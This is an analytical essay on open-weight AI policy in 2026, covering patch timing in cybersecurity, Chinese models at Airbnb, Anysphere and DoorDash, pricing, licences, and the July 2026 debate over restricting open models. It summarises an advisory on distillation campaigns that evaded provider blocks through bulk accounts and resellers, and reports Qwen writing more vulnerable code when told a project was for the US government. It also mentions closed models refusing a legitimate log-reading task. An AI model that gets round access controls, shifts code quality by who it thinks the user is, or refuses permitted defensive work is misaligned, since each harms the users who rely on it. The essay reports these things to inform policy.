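Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to give defenders everywhere open, frontier-level tools. At the time, an industry letter was urging lawmakers not to restrict open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports the reply from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called open models without dangerous abilities a public good but denied that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong natural advantage, he thought open access was at least as likely to help them more.

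Hugging Face's experience does not settle this disagreement. Its staff needed a model to read a log, and one about four months behind the frontier in hacking was good enough. This is a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but much weaker support for publishing a model that is far better at building attacks, because reading a log does not require that skill.

Suppose everyone gets such a model on the same day. A company that scans new software before releasing it has a clear advantage, because attackers usually don't have the code yet. With software already in use, both sides can start looking for flaws at the same time. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, while the attacker only has to build an attack and find someone who hasn't installed the fix. Equal access favours the defender if the fix is installed first, or if no attacker tries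 to exploit the flaw.

Attackers ignore most disclosed flaws but move quickly on the ones they want. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Among serious flaws that attackers did exploit, the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days in the third quarter of 2026, according to findings by the security company Rapid7 reported in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

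Repairs take far longer than three days. Moody's put the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit at 87 days, while Verizon put it at 43, up from 32 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Among customers of the testing company Synack, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, as Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports. These customers pay to have their systems tested, so they may well be quicker than most.

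A head start for vetted defenders can make up some of this difference. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking browsers about four months after Glasswing began. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and Microsoft's figures show how long users then take to install repairs:

| System | Median time to install | With two weeks to write the repair | Time left from a four-month head start |
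|---|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | About 2 weeks | About 1 month | About 3 months |
| Linux servers | Can exceed 10 weeks | About 3 months | About 1 month |
| Network appliances | Can exceed a year | More than a year | None |

These are rough estimates, and half of all machines take longer than the median. They also leave out the time before anyone reports the flaw, which can be the longest part. If a flaw is still waiting for review when attackers get a comparable model, defenders have gained nothing from their head start on that flaw.

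The large rise in AI-driven attacks that many people feared has not happened so far. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and said the surge in finding flaws had not led to a similar surge in exploiting them. However, its figures run only to the end of September, about a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

For widely used software that people repair within weeks or a few months, giving vetted users access first and publishing later looks better for now than giving everyone access at once. The case for waiting is weaker when an organisation can repair its systems in days, and waiting does little for those that hardly repair them. The security company Detectify found that its public-sector customers had fixed only 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws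 are over 90 days old* (2026). Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, says that telling such overloaded teams to patch faster is no longer realistic. He recommends limiting what an attacker can reach, for instance by dividing a network into separate parts.

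## Chinese open models inside American companies, and what they do to competition

Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model in an emergency, after closed American models refused the work. Most American companies that use Chinese models choose them because they are cheap and good enough for the job.

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating the use of Chinese open models at Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They added DoorDash, the food-delivery company, in July. The committees also considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November.

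The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans who see Chinese AI as a security threat, and they chose the three companies as illustrations. Their report is therefore better evidence of how companies use Chinese models than of how common that use is.

### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). As a precaution, Airbnb runs the models only on servers in the United States, and the House committees accepted that this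 substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

Anysphere went further and built its own product on a Chinese model. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which writes and edits software inside Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible starting models on their knowledge of programming, how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. Anysphere then trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and rewarded it for doing well on realistic programming tasks. By Anysphere's own measurements, Composer 2 was comparable to the leading models on public programming tests.

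Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The public learned of it only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, so early customers had no easy way of knowing that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese companies. It had put 25 approved families of these models to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That is a small sum for a company of its size, so many of the 25 may do only minor jobs. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said in July that the company sent the hardest tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, according to Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*.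 DoorDash said this worked better and cost less than using two Anthropic models.

The committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Running a model in the United States protects the data, but it does not change what the model learned in training. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen's answers denied that there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China. CBS also cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Qwen's code had 130% more security vulnerabilities when the researchers told it that the project was for the US government.

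Political bias probably matters little when a model summarises a complaint about a broken shower. Insecure code is a more serious concern for a product like Cursor, though the effect Booz Allen found depended on a particular kind of prompt. Anysphere's extra training may have removed such a tendency from Kimi, if it had one, but only tests of the finished product would show whether it remains.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

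The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, who cannot switch it off.

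The chairmen make a stronger argument when they say that models are harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product. Composer 2 is a clear example. If a government contractor used Cursor to write software, the contractor and the government might not have known that a Chinese model was involved.

The committees also examined Chinese military records. In July a tender for a cyber training centre required the supplier to include DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. Some American companies use the same model families. The records show that the Chinese military finds these models useful, but not that an American company helps it by running a downloaded copy.

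### Why published weights lower prices

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it, and must charge enough to help pay for training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, any company with suitable chips can sell access too. These hosts did not pay for the training, so their prices only have to cover chips, electricity, staff and some profit. If one host charges too much, a customer can move to another and keep the same model.

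Open weights also let a small company build a product without training a model from scratch. Without them, Anysphere would have had to train a very large model itself or pay a closed developer for every request. Anthropic, which sells its own programming tool, would have been both its supplier and its competitor. Even the House chairmen, in their letter to DoorDash, listed lower costs, customisation and less reliance on a few closed providers among the reasons for using Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

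UK AISI's hacking tests give some idea of the savings. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. In a second comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For 10,000 such tasks, the bills would be:

| Models | Closed model | Open-weight model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $125,000 | $2,800 | $122,200 |
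| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $151,700 | $61,200 | $90,500 |

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than the closed model, but GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper. These figures use each developer's advertised prices for its own service and exclude the cost of self-hosting. A company that answers customers' questions may also get quite different results from one that tests software for flaws.

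The choice of tasks also makes the cheaper models look better than they are, since it leaves out every task they sometimes got wrong. In practice, someone has to notice a failure and pay for another attempt. DoorDash's approach is one way to limit this problem. If a company could send 8,000 of the 10,000 tasks to GLM-5.2 and the hardest 2,000 to Opus 4.6, it would pay about $79,300 at UK AISI's prices, 48% less than using Opus for everything. But it would need a reliable way to tell in advance which tasks were hard.

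Self-hosting saves money only for heavy users. At these prices, a company with 1,000 tasks a year would pay about $6,120 to use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service. Buying and running the necessary hardware would cost more, so the company would do better to rent access from Z.ai or another host.

Companies that sell access to open models make larger claims. *美·유럽 기업들, 비용 절감 위해 中 AI모델로 이동 가속*, by the Korean journalist 최, summarises a *Financial Times* article in which the head of Together AI, an American company that hosts open models, said the best open models were 10 to 60 times cheaper than closed ones. UK AISI's result for V4-Pro is within that range, but its result for GLM-5.2 is well below it. The same article describes Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that moved entirely from Anthropic to DeepSeek's V4. Its founder said the change saved millions of dollars and improved performance on its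 main tasks.

### Counting the users

Nobody knows how widely American companies use Chinese models. The available figures count downloads, requests or spending, and each gives a different impression.

The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. An earlier study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face put new Chinese models at 17% and new American ones at 15.8%, according to TASS's *China surpasses US in market for open-source AI models*. The two studies counted different things, so the gap between 17% and 41% does not measure growth in the Chinese share.

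Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for millions of conversations, while an automated testing system might download the same file every day. CBS News reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen, but the model cannot have anywhere near 3 billion users. Small models also attract more downloads because more people can run them. By 2 September, GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the full GLM-5.3, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

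Data from routing services, which pass a developer's requests to a choice of models, show actual use. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026. But people who use a routing service are unusually willing to switch models, and the figures leave out companies that run models themselves and most users of ChatGPT and Claude, who don't go through a router. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models grew from 1% to 30% of all AI workloads worldwide between late 2024 and the end of 2025. That is close to the growth on OpenRouter, and routing data alone could not support a claim about all AI workloads.

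On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April 2026 to 23% in June, but its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. If it accounted for 3% of spending in June, for example, DeepSeek cost about a tenth as much per unit of use as the platform's other models did on average.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, from Bot Mutiny | 41% for Chinese models | How much people use a model after downloading it |
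| OpenRouter usage, from CBS News | Under 2% to more than 45% | Direct customers of closed developers, and self-hosting |
| Vercel usage, from Huang and Li | 1% to 23% for DeepSeek | Use outside Vercel, and the value of the work |
| Vercel spending, from Huang and Li | Low single digits for DeepSeek | Heavy use at very low prices |

Figures for spending on Chinese developers omit some large users of their models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Official trade or sales figures could therefore show almost no Chinese presence in a company whose customer service depends on Qwen.

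### Building on models and training them

Companies that build products benefit from cheap weights. Uber Eats uses Qwen in its search and delivery systems. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, uses Chinese models for simpler work and leading American models for high-stakes tasks. Even a company that stays with a closed provider can benefit if the provider lowers its prices for routine work to keep its customers.

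American companies that train open models are in a much harder position. Arcee has to persuade users to choose its models over Chinese ones that are free and may perform better. The committees reported that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Arcee also cannot easily recover its training costs by selling access, because other hosts can offer its published models without having paid to train them. Keeping its weights private would avoid that problem, but Arcee would still compete with hosts that sell cheap access to Qwen or GLM.

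Even without Chinese models, a small American developer would have to compete with free models from Nvidia (Nemotron) and Meta (Muse Spark Open). Both companies can pay for training with revenue from their other businesses.

Better American open models would reduce the use of Chinese ones, but they might earn their developers little. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which it could download for free, and it could have done the same with an equally good open model from an American company. That company would have gained prestige and perhaps a customer for technical support, but not necessarily enough money to pay for its next model.

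Smaller developers can earn money by adapting models for particular customers and by selling to organisations that will not use Chinese technology. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would enlarge the second market. Arcee's funding round in September suggests that investors see some prospect of profit.

Chinese weights can help American companies learn to train models. Before its full training run, Anysphere used a small Qwen model to study whether extra training on code would improve the final results. A start-up can also begin with a Chinese base model and compete on the later stages of training, which cost far less. But if enough companies do this, fewer American companies will have a commercial reason to train a base model.

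Closed developers lose some business too, though mostly at the cheaper end. DoorDash still pays for Fable on its hardest tasks. NTIA predicted roughly this pattern in 2024.

American policy has also driven some customers towards Chinese models. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, an investor at the venture capital firm RTP Global told European start-ups that a self-hosted Chinese model was safer than an American one, 최 reports. The government withdrew the controls, but customers had seen that it could cut them off from an American supplier.

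### State support and low prices

Many American critics argue that Chinese developers' prices are artificially low. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) says that the developers set them to undercut American competitors. The House chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies describing a familiar Chinese strategy of using state policy and capital to kill competition.

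State support can help a developer pay for training and sell access to its own service below cost, but it does not pay for an American host's chips and electricity. When Airbnb runs Qwen through a provider in the United States, the provider pays American running costs, and Qwen is apparently still cheap enough to be worth using. Part of the price advantage therefore comes from efficient models and from hosts not having to recover the cost of training. UK AISI's comparison cannot show how large that part is, because it uses the Chinese developers' own prices. A comparison using independent American hosts' prices would be more informative.

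Losses alone do not prove that a company is trying to destroy its rivals. Investors have also put hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI companies, but private investors expect a return, while a government may be content with influence. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with lasting ties to Chinese technology. Both are good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence that any particular company sets its prices to achieve it.

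A company that sells below cost usually hopes to raise its prices once its competitors have left the market. Publishing a model's weights makes this difficult, because customers can keep using the model and other hosts can keep selling access to it. The developer could still charge more for its next model or withhold its weights. If American developers had stopped competing by then, customers who needed a better model would have few alternatives.

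### Distillation

The US government's main accusation against Chinese developers is that they copied much of their progress from American models. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about this, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

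The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the scale and methods of the campaigns. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through unofficial resellers to hide the requests' origin. If a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

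According to Just Security, Anthropic had already reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In the September advisory, the agencies said that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

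DeepSeek allegedly used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it may have helped with later updates but not with the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. The models Moonshot allegedly used include gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to use it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it directed them.

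A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

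The two sides also disagree about how much of the Chinese models' progress is due to distillation. The advisory calls it the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

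Billions of tokens are a small amount of text by the standards of AI training. The small research models in *Deep Ignorance* were each trained on 550 billion tokens, so Chinese developers must have obtained most of their training data elsewhere. But a strong model's outputs can be far more useful than ordinary text, particularly late in training. In one Chinese experiment that NDTV describes, researchers turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for further training of a Qwen model. Distillation could therefore be essential to some skills and still account for only part of the model.

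Distillation does even less to explain low running costs, which depend largely on the model's size and design and on the chips that run it. Kimi K2.5 is relatively cheap to run because it uses only about 3% of its parameters at a time. Distillation can improve such a model's answers and reduce the developer's research spending. The agencies reasonably call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, since it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

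Smaller American developers may suffer more from this than closed laboratories. A company like Arcee that obeys OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms cannot use their best models to train a competitor, while its Chinese rivals allegedly do. It can instead use open-weight models whose licences allow it, including Chinese ones, but these models are weaker. It can also buy training data, but so can Chinese laboratories. The House committees cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling companies sell them about $500 million worth a year.

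The agencies' proposed defences could harm legitimate customers. The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that are active around the clock or reach their usage limits immediately, and to alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. An American start-up that runs programming agents overnight might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse results without knowing why.

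### New conditions for large hosts

In 2025 many Chinese developers adopted the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow almost any commercial use. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the leading ones have since adopted more restrictive terms. Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3 as a service to sign a commercial agreement. MiniMax requires an agreement from companies above a certain revenue, and prohibits some uses of its M3 model. Meanwhile, Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 for their models, although Meta attached some commercial terms to Muse Spark Open in October.

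The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the MIT text but requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model for any commercial purpose. The requirement applies if a company meets two tests. The company or an affiliate must offer models as a service, meaning that outsiders can run or fine-tune them with real control over the inputs, settings or training data. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. The House chairmen describe the new Chinese licences as requiring some large users to negotiate separate agreements, which does not quite fit these terms.

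The condition targets the largest cloud companies. According to noze, which examined the licence file, it does not cover products that build the model into particular features, or services that merely pass requests to another host. A delivery company could therefore use GLM-5.3 inside its own app, whatever its revenue. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without the condition.

The licence leaves two important matters unclear. Z.ai decides what the security review involves, and the only limit is that the review must be reasonable. The English text does not define "affiliates", although Brand and Lambert note that Chinese law defines the Chinese term. A small host partly owned by a giant technology company might need a lawyer to determine whether the condition applies.

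Z.ai's terms may keep a few giant hosts from offering GLM-5.3, but many smaller ones can still compete to offer it. Moonshot's terms give it a say over every company that wants to sell access to Kimi K3, and could let it take a share of their income. That would make Kimi K3 more like a closed model with several authorised sellers, even though anyone can download the weights.

The Chinese government may add restrictions of its own. In July Huang and Li reported that officials were considering stricter reviews before release, and might require developers to delay publication or limit foreign access if a model contained sensitive technology. The discussions were at an early stage. China cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and GLM-5.2 keeps its original MIT licence.

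A company that lost access to new Chinese models could therefore keep using its old ones, but they would gradually fall behind. DoorDash could switch most of its work to other models almost immediately, but a company like Anysphere, which did extensive further training on one Chinese base model, would have to repeat much of that training on another.

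## The July 2026 dispute over restricting open models

By the summer of 2026, many American companies depended on Chinese open models, and in July officials in Washington considered blocking access to them. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several benchmarks and cost far less to use, though it was still well behind them at hacking. Most of the American industry signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic also opposed a ban but declined to sign. The narrower question that remained was whether developers should have to pass a safety test before they publish a powerful model.

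### From a general ban to particular models

Officials had already considered four measures to restrict Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could add Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the listed foreign organisations with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about the laboratories. An executive order could require American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Commerce could also use its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four measures, but some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan,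 had left by the time K3 appeared.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and of using export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Later that day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies whose distillation amounted to theft, or to put them on the Entity List, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Moonshot had denied distillation the day before. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted the charge because Fable 5 had come out so soon before K3.

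Within days, the *New York Times* reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models on security grounds rather than impose blanket restrictions, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a fuller account that the newspaper published in August. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration set these ideas aside for the time being and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

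Some observers had expected much more. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. In September, Sharma (2026) described a listing in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* as still only under consideration. The White House also left open models out of its testing framework in August, but that decision is weak evidence of its plans for China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it was never suited to dealing with laboratories in a rival country.

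### What the industry letter argued

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on 24 July in his first post on X. It had 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but joined over the weekend, and by 28 July the letter had 77 signatories. Amazon signed later. The copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250 organisations, among them Arcee, Reflection and DoorDash.

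The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that a start-up or a university could build on an advanced model without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". Competition would spread from the models to the chips, cloud services and applications around them. Customers could control their own data and keep the improvements they made to a model, without being tied to one provider.

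On security, the signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They said that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that if more people can examine a model, more people can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

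They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights after releasing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they did not think these risks justified prohibition, and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying from closed models, but no sweeping limits on distillation as a technique. The requests are vague, since the signatories named no programme or sum of money and did not explain what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature.

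The letter also never mentions China, although the restrictions under discussion targeted Chinese models. This probably made it easier to sign, because a company could endorse American open models and open weights in general without defending Moonshot.

### Anthropic's answer

On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models because it would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

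He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger existed whether or not anyone published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems, meaning they might not behave as their developers intended. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier in both respects, because "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that a ban would miss the people likely to misuse them, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged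 that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

Amodei proposed three measures instead. First, the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Second, it should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. Third, "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing" for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether open models were more dangerous "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought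 China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

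### Who stood to gain

In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) thought some of the public concern was probably genuine but that everyone involved also had a business reason for opposing a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the companies that run those models could become its most important customers if OpenAI and Anthropic start using chips of their own design. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, which sells an AI programming tool, wants cheaper and more adaptable models to build on, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

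OpenAI had interests on both sides. It competes with cheap Chinese models, but it had reason to fear a government that decides which models companies may sell. It had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Anthropic depends on customers paying premium prices for closed models, and cheaper models that anyone can host threaten those prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

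The *New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying the government to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. An unnamed source similarly told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Neither report establishes exactly what either company asked for. OpenAI told the *Times* that open and closed models both had a role and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei's public denial concerned bans on open models as a category, so it could be true even if Anthropic had lobbied for narrower measures against Chinese developers, and he openly supports some such measures. The *Times* has a stake in the industry because it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

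### The arguments without the interests

The shared objection to a ban is sound. If Washington had banned K3, criminals and foreign intelligence services could still have downloaded it, while American companies that obeyed the law would have lost the use of it. Some of those companies use such models for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

Amodei went too far, though, in saying that whether American businesses use Chinese models is "certainly irrelevant" to the military danger. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until its open models became popular with programmers, and that this attention helped it grow. Under K3's licence, Moonshot can also charge the American companies that host the model, though a company that runs it only for itself pays nothing. American demand may therefore help pay for the next Chinese model,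 which could matter to Amodei's main worry, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

The letter's claim about defence is too general. In cybersecurity, the balance between attackers and defenders depends heavily on how fast people install security patches, and some install them within weeks. No defence against a new biological virus is that quick, and the letter doesn't discuss biology. Amodei's warning is about what future models may be able to do. It shows why "demonstrated harms" is a poor standard to apply to every kind of risk, but not that current models are too dangerous to publish.

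The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Nearly all users of a program want its flaws fixed, but people who want to misuse a model can keep using the old version. The signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights, but they do not explain how outside scrutiny makes up for that.

Mandatory testing deals with this problem better because it comes before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reasonably argues that one can think a ban is a terrible idea without concluding that open models should be exempt from safety requirements. Sacks dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

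However, Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to a model that fails. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In Anthropic's September study, GLM-5.3 was already close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If developers could not publish models that failed the test, and still could not make safeguards permanent, mandatory testing might keep all the strongest open models private. That could be the right result if the tests were good. But it would be a serious restriction, and a company that depends on those models for its business would have reason to oppose it even without a ban on open weights as a category.

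Testing would also be harder to impose on Chinese developers than on American ones. Just Security suggests allowing models onto the American market only after they pass. It notes that China already screens models before their public release there, though largely to control their content. Access to the American market is a strong incentive for a company offering a closed service. But if a company ignored the test and released a downloadable model, the result would be much like a ban, because law-abiding Americans would lose the model while attackers could still use it, which is Amodei's own objection. Unless China took part, mandatory testing would constrain Meta or Reflection more than Moonshot.

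Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, made a different case against open weights. He called them "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. His point about investment is a serious one, since anyone who hosts a published model can undercut the company that paid to train it. But in early 2026 developers of closed models still attracted most of the money invested in AI start-ups, even as Chinese open models spread quickly, so the discouragement was evidently not very strong at that point. The prediction about communism is much more speculative, and the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is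 a bad idea* recalls that Microsoft's chief executive said something similar about the free operating system Linux in 2000.

### What the law can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. He begins with two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make them available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

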